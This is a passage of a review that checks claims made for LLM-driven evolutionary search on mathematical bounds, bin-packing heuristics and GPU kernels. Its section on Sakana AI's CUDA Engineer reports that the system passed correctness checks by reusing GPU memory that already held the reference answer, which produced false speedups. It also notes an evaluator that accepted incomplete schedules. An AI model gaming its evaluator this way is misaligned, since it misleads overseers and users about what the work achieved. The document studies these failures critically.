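Hints help some methods more than others. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent mistakes their own system tended to make. In an earlier version of the study, Gideoni and colleagues gave independent sampling a prompt with an exact routine for calculating the best radii from the centres, and it found ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. So when each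 system uses its own prompt, differences in their results may be due to the prompts as much as to the systems.

### The uncertainty inequality

All three methods reached exactly AlphaEvolve's bound on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that something other than the search limited their results. The problem concerns an even function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be at most 0 at 0 and non-negative far from 0. The value f̂(0) is the area under f, counting parts below the axis as negative. Since this area is not positive, f must be negative somewhere unless it is zero everywhere, and the same is true of f̂.

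Let A(f) be the distance from 0 beyond which f never dips below zero again. The inequality is A(f)·A(f̂) ≥ C, meaning that the dips of f and f̂ can't both stay very close to 0. The problem is to find the largest possible C, and any suitable function gives an upper bound. A simple one is

f(x) = x²(2πx² − 3)e^(−πx²).

This function is its own Fourier transform and is zero at 0. It is negative for small x and non-negative once x² reaches 3/(2π). Both distances are therefore the square root of 3/(2π), so C is at most their product, 3/(2π), or about 0.477.

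The example multiplies a combination of two Hermite polynomials by a bell curve. Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger used four Hermite polynomials in 2017 to get 0.3523. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the same form with three coefficients to choose, and it reached 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and both baselines found the same value, probably because functions of this form can't do much better.

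Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical problems. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the bound to 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved it by searching within the old one.

Cohn and Gonçalves had already proved a much better bound in *An optimal uncertainty principle in twelve dimensions via modular forms* (2017), showing that C is at most about 0.3283. They chose the function's double roots, the points where it touches zero without crossing it, and calculated the polynomial from those instead of choosing its coefficients. They adjusted the roots by numerical optimization and checked the final bound in exact rational arithmetic. So AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 was not a record when Google DeepMind announced it in 2025, and neither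 was the 0.3482 of 2026.

| Work | What the search could choose | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger, 2017 | Coefficients of four Hermite polynomials | 0.3523 |
| Cohn and Gonçalves, 2017 | Five double roots | 0.3283 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Three coefficients | 0.3521 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | Twelve double roots | 0.3216 |
| Gideoni and colleagues, 2026 | Coefficients of eight Hermite polynomials | 0.3482 |

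AlphaEvolve did much better after it was given the double-root formulation, which specialists had devised eight years earlier. With six roots it matched the 2017 bound, and with twelve it reached 0.3216. Georgiev and colleagues, who ran the search, acknowledge that this is weaker than an unpublished bound of 0.3102 by Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves. The specialist paper *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) nevertheless lists AlphaEvolve's bound as the best currently known, so the published record seems to be AlphaEvolve's.

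There may be little room for further improvement. Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Ramos (2020), in *New Sign Uncertainty Principles*, studied a version of the problem with finite lists of numbers in place of functions. From the pattern in their calculations, they conjectured that C is exactly 1/(2φ), about 0.3090, where φ is the golden ratio. They also suggested that the best function may be zero throughout certain intervals. A polynomial times a bell curve can't be zero throughout an interval, so searches restricted to this form could only approximate such a function.

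### Comparisons at equal cost

Several experiments are evidence that the evolutionary procedure helps. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly better when it could build on earlier programs. Lange and colleagues made a similar comparison for ShinkaEvolve on circle packing. A version that always rewrote the first program, without feedback, did worst. Another version, which always rewrote the best program so far, improved quickly and then stalled. The full system, which also favours programs it has rewritten less often, kept improving.

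*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in an engineering task, writing programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method was run ten times, with 64 requests to the same model per run. Plain prompting improved little after the first few programs, while the evolutionary versions kept improving.

Comparisons like these usually give every method the same number of programs, which favours evolution. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier code and grows as the search goes on, while the prompt for an independent sample contains only the task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers charge for language models. Across 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks,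 an evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. With the tokens used for one evolved program, a researcher could draw nearly six independent samples on average.

With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling did slightly better in one of those 12. Evolution did 23% to 28% better in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

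Part of evolution's apparent advantage came from an evaluator that accepted incomplete schedules. One system evolved a scheduling program that scored five times as high as the baseline but scheduled only 3 of the 300 required transactions. After Oved and colleagues excluded programs that left transactions out, the system's advantage fell to 2%.

The comparison still understates what evolution can do. The researchers had a limited pool of samples, so they could compare the methods only up to about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used. The evolutionary runs were still improving at that point, while the last doubling of samples had not improved the result on circle packing.

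A difference of a few percent can also matter a great deal to someone trying to set a record. Evolution's advantage on circle packing was between 1% and 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve had raised the record for 26 circles by only 0.07%. A method that comes within 1% of the best result may be good enough for scheduling but never find a new mathematical bound.

Georgiev and colleagues give the best evidence that AlphaEvolve has an advantage over cheap sampling. They report that it beat the published bound for the first autocorrelation inequality with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model, spread over many runs. ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines failed to reach that bound with $20 each. But the evolutionary procedure may not explain the difference. AlphaEvolve was running in search mode, so each program benefited from all the earlier computation. The few dollars also exclude the cost of the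 processors that ran the programs, and the two studies used different prompts and evaluators.

Only a comparison using the same model, prompt, evaluator and budget could show whether one search system outperforms another. *TurboEvolve* (2026) comes close to this for open systems by comparing its own system with re-runs of OpenEvolve and two others at matched cost. For AlphaEvolve, it uses only a published figure, because no public version was available for a matched re-run.

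### Who or what earns the credit

The division of credit varies from problem to problem, but the re-runs support a few general judgements.

Problem formulation has the best-documented effect on results. On the uncertainty inequality, very different searches reached the same value, and all of them improved when people changed the set of functions they could search. Formulation can also limit results. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius of each circle at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at the same sum of radii, 2.514. Georgiev and colleagues, who chose which kind of program to use themselves, got much better results from programs that search for a construction than from programs that build one directly.

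The language model deserves some of the credit, especially for known results. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the function that makes the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result about Fourier transforms, as tight as possible. It proposed a bell curve, the known answer, immediately or after one or two rounds. They concluded that the model had recognized the problem, so the evolutionary search contributed almost nothing.

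Model quality matters more on harder problems. On the first autocorrelation inequality, a model that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per token needed only about twice as many calls, so it was cheaper overall. On Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Yet runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model suggested different ideas.

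There is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps on some problems, but much less evidence that elaborate rules for choosing those programs help. On the Heilbronn problem, for example, independent sampling did badly in both studies. But conditioned sampling, which showed the model earlier programs picked at random, matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365 and beat ShinkaEvolve.

Expert advice is harder to measure because developers seldom report all of it. Georgiev and colleagues write that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, and they credit their best results to combining human expertise with AlphaEvolve's computing power.

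AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres remain the hardest result to explain. No open system or baseline in the $20 comparison came within 150 spheres of it, so AlphaEvolve's run must have had something the others lacked. That could have been a larger budget, a better starting arrangement, expert advice or a better search procedure, but nobody outside Google can yet tell which.

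## Testing FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics on new cases

Besides cap sets, FunSearch produced heuristics, or rules of thumb, for packing items into bins. A program can check whether a cap set is valid, but a packing heuristic has to work on unseen items, so checking it means trying it on new cases and working out why it succeeds or fails.

### First fit, best fit and FunSearch's claim

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time. Each must go into a bin with enough room before the next arrives, and must stay there. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Assigning jobs to machines in a computing cluster is a similar problem.

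First fit puts each item into the earliest bin with enough room, while best fit puts it into the fullest bin with enough room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

Suppose each bin holds 150 units and items of 90, 100, 35, 50 and 25 arrive in that order. The first two need separate bins, which leaves gaps of 60 and 50. First fit puts the 35 into the first bin, the 50 into the second and the 25 into the first, which fills both bins exactly. Best fit puts the 35 into the second bin, where the gap is smaller, and the 50 into the first. The remaining gaps of 10 and 15 are too small for the 25, so best fit needs a third bin. If the 100 arrives before the 90, both rules need three bins. On average, best fit does slightly better than first fit.

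Romera-Paredes and colleagues started from best fit and used FunSearch to evolve a function that scores every bin for each arriving item, which goes into the bin with the highest score. They evolved one heuristic on 20 sequences of 120 items, with random sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. They evolved another on five sequences of 5,000 items, with a bin capacity of 100 and sizes from a Weibull distribution, which is hump-shaped and resembles the distributions in many real scheduling problems. They tested both on new sequences, some of them longer, drawn from the same distributions. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number any packing needs.

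| Test sequences | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

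Each uniform test set contains 20 sequences. With 120 items per sequence, FunSearch's heuristic uses only about five fewer bins than best fit in total across all 20 sequences. With 1,000 items, it uses about ten fewer bins per sequence, out of roughly 400.

No exact check can establish a result like this, because even 120 items with sizes drawn from a uniform distribution can form about 10^229 sequences. The claim is about an average, so one badly packed sequence doesn't refute it. Random samples can support it, but only for the distribution they come from. A heuristic may have adapted to that distribution, just as a kernel can adapt to its test inputs.

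### Ten rules on twelve datasets

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved heuristics and five traditional rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Three of the evolved heuristics came from FunSearch: the uniform and Weibull heuristics above and a second one for uniform sizes. The other two came from researchers working on Evolution of Heuristics, a later system that evolves written descriptions along with the code. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. Most of the datasets were designed for packing with all the items known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items.

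The heuristics did well on the distributions used to evolve them. On Weibull sequences of 5,000 items, FunSearch's Weibull heuristic used 0.69% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.14% for best fit, which is close to the published result.

On the 12 datasets, however, best fit ranked first, with an average excess of 5.85%. Other heuristics beat it on only two datasets. FunSearch's uniform heuristic ranked second and was close to best fit on most datasets, but never won outright. The second uniform heuristic won one dataset but did poorly overall.

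The Weibull heuristic came last on every dataset, using an average of 113.21% more bins than the lower bound. One of the datasets also had Weibull sizes, but with different parameters. The best rule on that dataset was one of the two from the Evolution of Heuristics project.

To see which kinds of sequence suit which rule, Sim and colleagues used a conventional evolutionary algorithm to search for 100 sequences per rule on which that rule beat the other nine. They found none for next fit, which keeps only one bin open at a time. They described the 900 sequences found for the other rules by features such as those used to analyse time series, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The sequences on which FunSearch's uniform heuristic won lay in the same region as those on which best fit won, while each of the Weibull-trained heuristics had its own region.

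They also counted how often a rule that did not win was still within 1% of the winner.

| Rule | On the specially evolved sequences | On the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 12% | 40% |
| First fit | 9% | 20% |
| FunSearch, uniform | 20% | 30% |
| FunSearch, second uniform | 28% | 27% |
| FunSearch, Weibull | 0% | 0.07% |

FunSearch's uniform heuristics did better than best fit on the specially evolved sequences and worse on the 12 datasets. Sim and colleagues think this is probably because the evolved sequences all had item sizes between 20 and 100, as in FunSearch's training, while sizes in the datasets varied widely. These heuristics therefore seem to work on unfamiliar orderings but not on unfamiliar sizes.

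Tuning the numerical constants in the evolved code changed the average result on the 12 datasets by at most 2.5%. Sim and colleagues suggest that no amount of tuning could make such specialized heuristics general. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because they tuned each heuristic on the distribution it came from. Tuning it separately for each new distribution could have a very different effect.

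### The rule inside the evolved code

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examined how the heuristics work. The uniform heuristic is a list of conditions on the gap that an item would leave in a bin. Gaps of up to 7 score at least 1, gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and larger gaps score 0.99. An empty bin is always available and also scores 0.99, so the heuristic never leaves a gap between 8 and 21. Most of the conditions therefore have no effect, and the heuristic amounts to using a bin if the item fits tightly and otherwise using the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

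The rule works because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 is useless but a gap of 25 may still be filled. In the earlier example, the rule puts the 35 with the 90 instead of the 100, and needs only two bins whichever of the two large items arrives first. But if the sequence consists only of the 100 and the 35, the rule opens a second bin for the 35, although both would fit in one. The rule uses extra bins early on because later items may fill the gaps.

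Herrmann and Pallez confirmed both effects on 1,000 new random sequences. The uniform heuristic used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit with 500 items, in line with the 2023 figures, but more bins than best fit with fewer than about 90 items. The rule also helps explain why the heuristic came second in the earlier benchmark. When bin capacities are in the thousands, gaps of 21 or less are rare, so the heuristic behaves almost like first fit.

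The Weibull heuristic was much harder to understand. For an item of size s, a bin with b units left and a largest remaining capacity of c, it first calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

It then reverses the sign of this score unless the item fits exactly, and subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin in the list. The last step makes little sense as a packing principle. Herrmann and Pallez could explain the heuristic only by comparing its choices, item by item, with those of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. They found that it roughly follows worst fit but opens a new bin if the gap left would be less than about 20, a threshold that doesn't appear in the code.

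They combined these findings into a family of simple rules with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the open bins where it would leave a gap larger than b, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

For the uniform distribution, the best settings were a = 5 and b = 24, with first fit in the second step. This rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull distribution, the best settings were a = 1 and b = 21, with worst fit in the second step. This rule used 0.12% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic and 3.39% fewer than best fit. All their experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for one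 FunSearch experiment.

The simple rules also performed best on every other uniform and Weibull distribution that Herrmann and Pallez tried. That comparison was less fair, because they chose new values of a and b for each distribution but did not evolve new FunSearch heuristics. They acknowledge that any fixed pair of values is as specialized as the evolved code. In practice, though, two numbers are much easier to adjust than a whole program.

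Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing results are too little evidence for a "mathematical discovery". In their view, such a claim requires novelty, significance and conceptual understanding as well as better scores. They found that the evolved code was readable but not truly interpretable, and that simpler methods could easily achieve the same improvement.

Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing something better than best fit existed probably helped them. FunSearch deserves some credit for that. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the main idea in 2023, which is to use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave a larger gap. Herrmann and Pallez made this idea precise and showed that most of the remaining code was unnecessary.

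### Earlier heuristics for the same distribution

In *CHAMP*, Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) had already evolved heuristics for the same uniform distribution that FunSearch used, with a bin capacity of 150 and item sizes from 20 to 100. Herrmann and Pallez are therefore wrong about this distribution when they argue that FunSearch's gains were easy partly because nobody had studied these distributions before.

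Their method needed no language model. It used a table with a row for each possible remaining capacity and a column for each item size. Each entry was a score, and each item went into the bin with the highest score. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly changes the best candidates, searched for good tables.

Özcan and Parkes (2011) illustrated the method in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* with bins of capacity 6 and items of size 2 or 3. Three 2s or two 3s fill a bin exactly, while a 2 and a 3 leave a gap of 1 that no item can fill. The ideal rule is never to mix the sizes in a bin, but best fit and first fit both mix them and fill bins to only 92.25% on average. The best evolved tables kept the sizes apart and reached 99.999%.

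In the larger case that FunSearch later tackled, Asta and colleagues reached an average fullness of 97.88%, compared with 95.82% for best fit. That means about 2.1% fewer bins, close to the gain from FunSearch's heuristic on sequences of 500 items. A conventional search had therefore found an improvement of similar size seven years before FunSearch. These results don't show which heuristic is better, because Asta and colleagues used sequences of 100,000 items.

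The earlier researchers had also recognized much of the principle. Özcan and Parkes noted that their best tables mostly avoided leaving gaps too small for any item. Asta and colleagues found in another case that banning such gaps completely made the results much worse, so a good rule must sometimes accept a little waste. They also warned that the best rule for long sequences may differ from the best for short ones.

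Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not cite these two studies, though they cited other work on evolved packing heuristics, including one that beat best fit by using a record of earlier items. FunSearch's particular code may well be new, but researchers had already evolved heuristics that beat best fit on this distribution.

### What the 2023 paper claimed

The original FunSearch paper largely supports the defence that its developers never claimed to have found a better rule for all bin packing. It reports that the heuristics beat first fit and best fit "on simulated data" and on "well-studied distributions of interest". Its claims of generalization concern longer sequences with the same range of item sizes. The failures on the 12 datasets therefore don't contradict its results.

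The abstract is worded less carefully, mentioning improvements on "widely used baselines" without naming a distribution. Google DeepMind went further in its announcement, presenting "more effective algorithms" for bin packing as a demonstration of practical usefulness. A reader could reasonably conclude that the new heuristics would replace best fit in general, but the benchmark by Sim and colleagues shows they cannot.

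The criticism about mathematical discovery also needs some qualification, because Herrmann and Pallez's verdict on the packing heuristics does not affect the cap set result. The FunSearch paper's abstract bases its claim about open problems on the cap sets and introduces bin packing to show that FunSearch has other uses. The verdict does matter for the paper's title and introduction, which present both kinds of result as discoveries.

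The narrow claim can still be useful to a company whose items always come from one stable distribution, because it doesn't need a rule that works on all 12 datasets. The company would have to know that distribution, have long enough sequences and notice if the item sizes changed. It should also try the two-number rule before paying for an evolutionary search.

### Re-runs with other models

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that every FunSearch run on bin packing beat best fit, and an outside group has since obtained a similar but smaller gain. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of the search and tested it on bin packing before using it on another problem. They ran it with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for six days on four H100 GPUs, and chose their final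 heuristic by its results on separate sequences of 250 items.

| Uniform test sequences | Best fit | FunSearch | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.30% |
| 250 items | 6.06% | 4.19% | 4.92% |
| 500 items | 5.37% | 3.11% | 4.20% |
| 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% | 3.92% |

The re-run matched FunSearch on the shortest sequences, but on the longest its improvement over best fit was only about 40% as large as FunSearch's. Saketos and colleagues suggest that FunSearch may have used far more computing power. The model and parts of the code were also different, so the experiment can't show what caused the gap.

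*GigaEvo* (2025), a paper on an open-source evolutionary system, reports matching FunSearch on the uniform distribution and reducing the Weibull excess from 0.68% to 0.55%. The search used about 200 language-model calls, while FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples. For 5,000 items, the Weibull improvement saves two or three bins out of about 2,000. It is about as large as the 0.12% that Herrmann and Pallez gained with their two-number rule, although the two tests used different sequences.

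### Scoring the worst cases

FunSearch scored its packing heuristics by their average result, so large gains on some sequences could hide losses on others. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues studied this problem with newer language models in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026). In one experiment, a heuristic had to accept or reject requests to a language model as they arrived, with limited GPU capacity and no knowledge of how many more would come. The researchers developed heuristics on two days of requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and tested them on five later days.

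Heuristics chosen by their average improvement beat the first-come, first-served baseline by 29.8% on average, but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. Most of these streams were short. The heuristics rejected low-value requests to save room for higher-value ones, but the stream ended before those arrived. FunSearch's uniform heuristic does worse than best fit on short sequences for much the same reason.

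Two methods added difficult cases to the training data, but their heuristics still lost to the baseline on 7.4% and 10.4% of streams. Both methods still selected heuristics by average performance, so gains on some cases could outweigh losses on others.

Karimi and colleagues changed the score instead. For each stream, they subtracted the baseline's cost from the new heuristic's cost, so a negative difference was an improvement. They then minimized the average of the worst 5% of these differences. If that average is negative, the overall average must be negative too. The resulting heuristics did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams, and even their worst 5% of results were on average 6.0% better than the baseline. However, their average improvement across all streams fell to 12.3%.

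Packing virtual machines onto servers involved no such trade-off. The new heuristics achieved a 14% larger average improvement than heuristics chosen by their average performance, and a 25% larger improvement on the worst 5% of cases.

The researchers also tested each final heuristic on fresh workloads and calculated a statistical upper limit for the average of its worst 5% of differences. If the limit was below zero, they certified the improvement with 99% confidence. Across seven problems, 24 of 35 heuristics passed. This is stronger evidence than a good average on 20 sequences, but the certificate applies only to the distribution the workloads came from. A certified packing heuristic could still fail if the item sizes changed, as FunSearch's Weibull heuristic did.

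## The withdrawn speedups of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

FunSearch's packing heuristics achieved the scores their developers published, and critics mainly questioned how far those scores carried over to other data. Sakana AI's first kernel results had a more basic fault, in that some of the advertised speedups were false. The evaluator had failed to check some kernels properly. Outside programmers noticed the problem within about a day because the company had published the kernels.

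### The February 2025 announcement

Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. As Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system's kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. It reported a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and smaller speedups for entire neural networks, from 1.24 times for the image-recognition network EfficientNetB2 to about 7 times for a simple recurrent network.

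The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), describes a system with four stages. Language models first rewrite the PyTorch code in a simpler form, then translate it into a working kernel. An evolutionary search makes the kernel faster, and the last stage adds successful kernels from related tasks to the prompt. The researchers tried the system on all 250 tasks of KernelBench.

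| KernelBench level | Tasks | Kernel at least as fast as PyTorch | Median speedup, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 100 | 63 | 1.13 |
| 2: short combinations | 100 | 93 | 1.54 |
| 3: entire networks | 50 | 30 | 1.29 |
| All | 250 | 186 | 1.34 |

The paper's abstract gives a median speedup of 1.52, but only over the 186 successful tasks, so the median could not have been below 1. Over all tasks, the typical gain was about a third. The announcement instead led with a few extreme cases.

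PyTorch can also compile a model, merging and rearranging its operations before running them. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, the company also claimed speedups of up to 10 to 100 times over compiled PyTorch code. The paper, however, reported that the new kernels matched or beat compiled code on 149 of the 250 tasks, and that the median speedup for entire networks was 0.92, a slowdown.

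Sakana AI also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, and the paper described more than 17,000 of them as "verified".

### How reused memory can fake a result

Users who downloaded the kernels could not reproduce the speedups. One kernel, advertised as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, ran about 3 times slower when they timed it.

The company later blamed a memory exploit in its evaluation code. In general terms, a kernel can pass a test in this way without doing the work:

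1. The evaluator runs the reference implementation, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator saves a copy of the answer and frees the block. PyTorch does not erase freed memory, but keeps it for the next request of a similar size.
3. The new kernel's code requests memory for its output and receives the same block, with the correct answer still in it.
4. The kernel does little or none of the calculation and leaves the block as it is.
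5. The evaluator compares the block with its saved copy, finds a perfect match and records a very short running time.

A simple bug can start this. If a kernel fails to write most of its output, a leaky evaluator of this kind gives it a top score, and the search then builds on that kernel.

Testing with new random inputs would not expose the fault, because the reference implementation would leave a new correct answer in memory each time. The fault would show up if the new kernel ran before the reference, or if the memory were filled with invalid values before the new kernel ran.

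Two timings of the same kernel also conflicted, which was a second warning sign. A kernel does essentially the same work every time it runs on inputs of the same size, so careful timings should roughly agree. If only one of them implies an enormous speedup, at least one did not measure the intended calculation. The sensible response is to find out why before publishing either number.

Halfacree writes that Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because of a similar fault, in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Removing the cases the company knew about did not fix the problem.

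### The company's admission

By 24 February the company had said in a statement, quoted by Halfacree, that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company had since made its evaluator more robust. It apologized deeply to its readers for the "oversight" and promised a revised paper.

David Ha, the company's chief executive, soon gave a much lower estimate. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia story, preliminary results put the gains closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1x to 2x. The February paper's medians of 1.34x and 1.52x fall in this range, but they do not confirm it because they came from the faulty evaluator.

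### The old benchmark with and without its flawed tasks

In September 2025 Sakana AI published a replacement paper by Lange and colleagues. The web page that had carried the announcement now shows only that paper's abstract.

The replacement describes a revised system with newer language models, more rewrites per round and an extra stage of checking. Its results therefore show what this later version could do under stricter tests, but they do not correct the February figures kernel by kernel.

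Lange and colleagues first ran the new system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. They then excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, using criteria inspired by those of the evaluation group METR, and the average fell to 1.49x. They excluded almost half of the tasks, including about 70 from Level 2.

Two kernels on excluded tasks show what "contaminated" can mean. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix and ran 51 times faster than PyTorch. A diagonal matrix has zeros except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row by one number. The PyTorch baseline did a full matrix multiplication anyway, which for n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications instead of n². The kernel's output is correct, but scaling the rows directly in PyTorch would give most of the same speedup.

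In February the company advertised a speedup of about 57x on this kind of operation as a success. Seven months later it presented a similar figure as an example of a fake speedup, because its researchers now recognized that the baseline was poor.

The other kernel reached a speedup of 124 on a task that consists of a three-dimensional convolution followed by several simpler steps. One of these averages over all the channels, which leaves a single number at each position. A later step, softmax, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a list with only one number always gives 1. The remaining steps turn every 1 into the same constant, so the output does not depend on the input. The kernel used the value 1 for the softmax and therefore did not need the result of the compute-heavy convolution.

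That kernel also gives the right output for the task as written. The task is flawed, so a better correctness test would not remove the speedup. The reused memory in February was a different problem, because a kernel could pass without calculating the answer, even though that answer depended on the input.

A few such cases can greatly raise an average. If 3.13 is a plain average over 200 tasks, including these two kernels, the two kernels account for about 0.87 of it. The lower figure of 1.49 is also uncertain, because most of the exclusions depend on a language model's judgement that the baseline was inefficient or did unnecessary work.

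### The design of robust-kbench

Lange and colleagues also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which covers far fewer operations than KernelBench but tests each more thoroughly. The operations come from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the image network ResNet, and language models such as Llama.

A kernel has to match the reference implementation within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for several input sizes, ways of setting the network's initial weights, and random seeds. In one task, the batches contain 4 or 64 inputs, and each input has 128 or 4,096 numbers. A kernel that relies on one fixed size or on a peculiarity of one set of weights should fail.

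The benchmark also supports several timing methods. When the researchers timed their finished kernels with different methods, the size of the speedups varied but the overall pattern stayed the same. Their main figures are averages over 2,000 runs, after 25 warm-up runs.

Some tasks include the backward pass, which the February system left out. A network's forward pass turns an input into an output. During training, the backward pass then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A kernel without a backward pass can speed up a trained network but is of limited use for training one.

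Three language-model checkers screen kernels before the GPU test. Measured accuracy was 82% for the checker that looks for code that will not compile, 80% for the one that looks for faulty memory access and 73% for the one that looks for wrong numerical results. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, which the researchers had also used to tune the checkers' prompts. Half of the kernels were faulty, so guessing would give 50%. With so few examples, the numerical checker's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 86%, even before allowing for the tuning.

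This is too unreliable to certify a kernel, but a faulty kernel that the checkers accept still has to pass the test on the GPU, and rejecting a good kernel only loses a usable candidate. In forward-pass tasks, the checkers saved work by raising the share of valid kernels among those sent to the GPU from 55–70% to 80–85%.

### Results on the new benchmark

The speedups on robust-kbench depend heavily on which version of the PyTorch code is the baseline. The table gives results on the H100, the NVIDIA chip used during the search.

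| Operation | Speedup over ordinary PyTorch | Speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 12.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama RMSNorm | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.91 | 24.87 |
| Linear layer | 2.21 | 6.16 |
| Linear layer with ReLU | 2.65 | 5.58 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Cross-entropy, backward | 0.97 | 1.98 |
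| Linear layer, backward | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| Linear layer with ReLU, backward | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Max pooling, backward | 1.14 | 1.09 |

The two largest speedups disappear when each kernel is compared with whichever PyTorch version is faster. The LayerNorm kernel is then more than five times slower than PyTorch, and the cross-entropy kernel is slightly slower. Of the 12 kernels, eight are still faster than PyTorch, with speedups between 1.09 and 3.40, one is about as fast, and three are slower. These gains are useful, since each kernel cost about $5 and took less than two hours on four GPUs, but they are far below the range announced in February.

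Many of the speedups carried over to other chips but were smaller. The ResNet kernel's speedup over ordinary PyTorch fell from 2.49x to 1.34x on an RTX 4090 and 1.40x on an A6000. The backward kernel for max pooling became slower than PyTorch on both.

The benchmark checks that a kernel is correct for several input sizes, but the search had optimized its speed for only one. When Lange and colleagues tried other sizes, the ResNet kernel kept its advantage, while the LayerNorm kernel and the one for a linear layer with ReLU lost performance.

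*Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a formal language for specifying what a kernel must do, treats the whole Sakana case as a failure to test on held-out input sizes. If a matrix kernel should work for any size, the test should include sizes outside the benchmark. That rule would expose kernels that are correct only for familiar inputs. It would not by itself have exposed the reused memory, because the reference implementation would have left the correct answer in that memory for a new size too.

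The September paper also compares the full search with simple sampling. Lange and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 40 kernels per task and kept the fastest. Their own system also had 40 attempts. The speedups were almost equal on a plain linear layer, at 2.1 and 2.21, and sampling did better on cross-entropy, with 1.83 against 0.91. But sampling reached only 0.39 on a linear layer with ReLU, against 2.65 for the full system, and did very badly on backward passes. The full system used several models, including stronger reasoning models, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from evolution.

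### A recheck and a re-run of the February system

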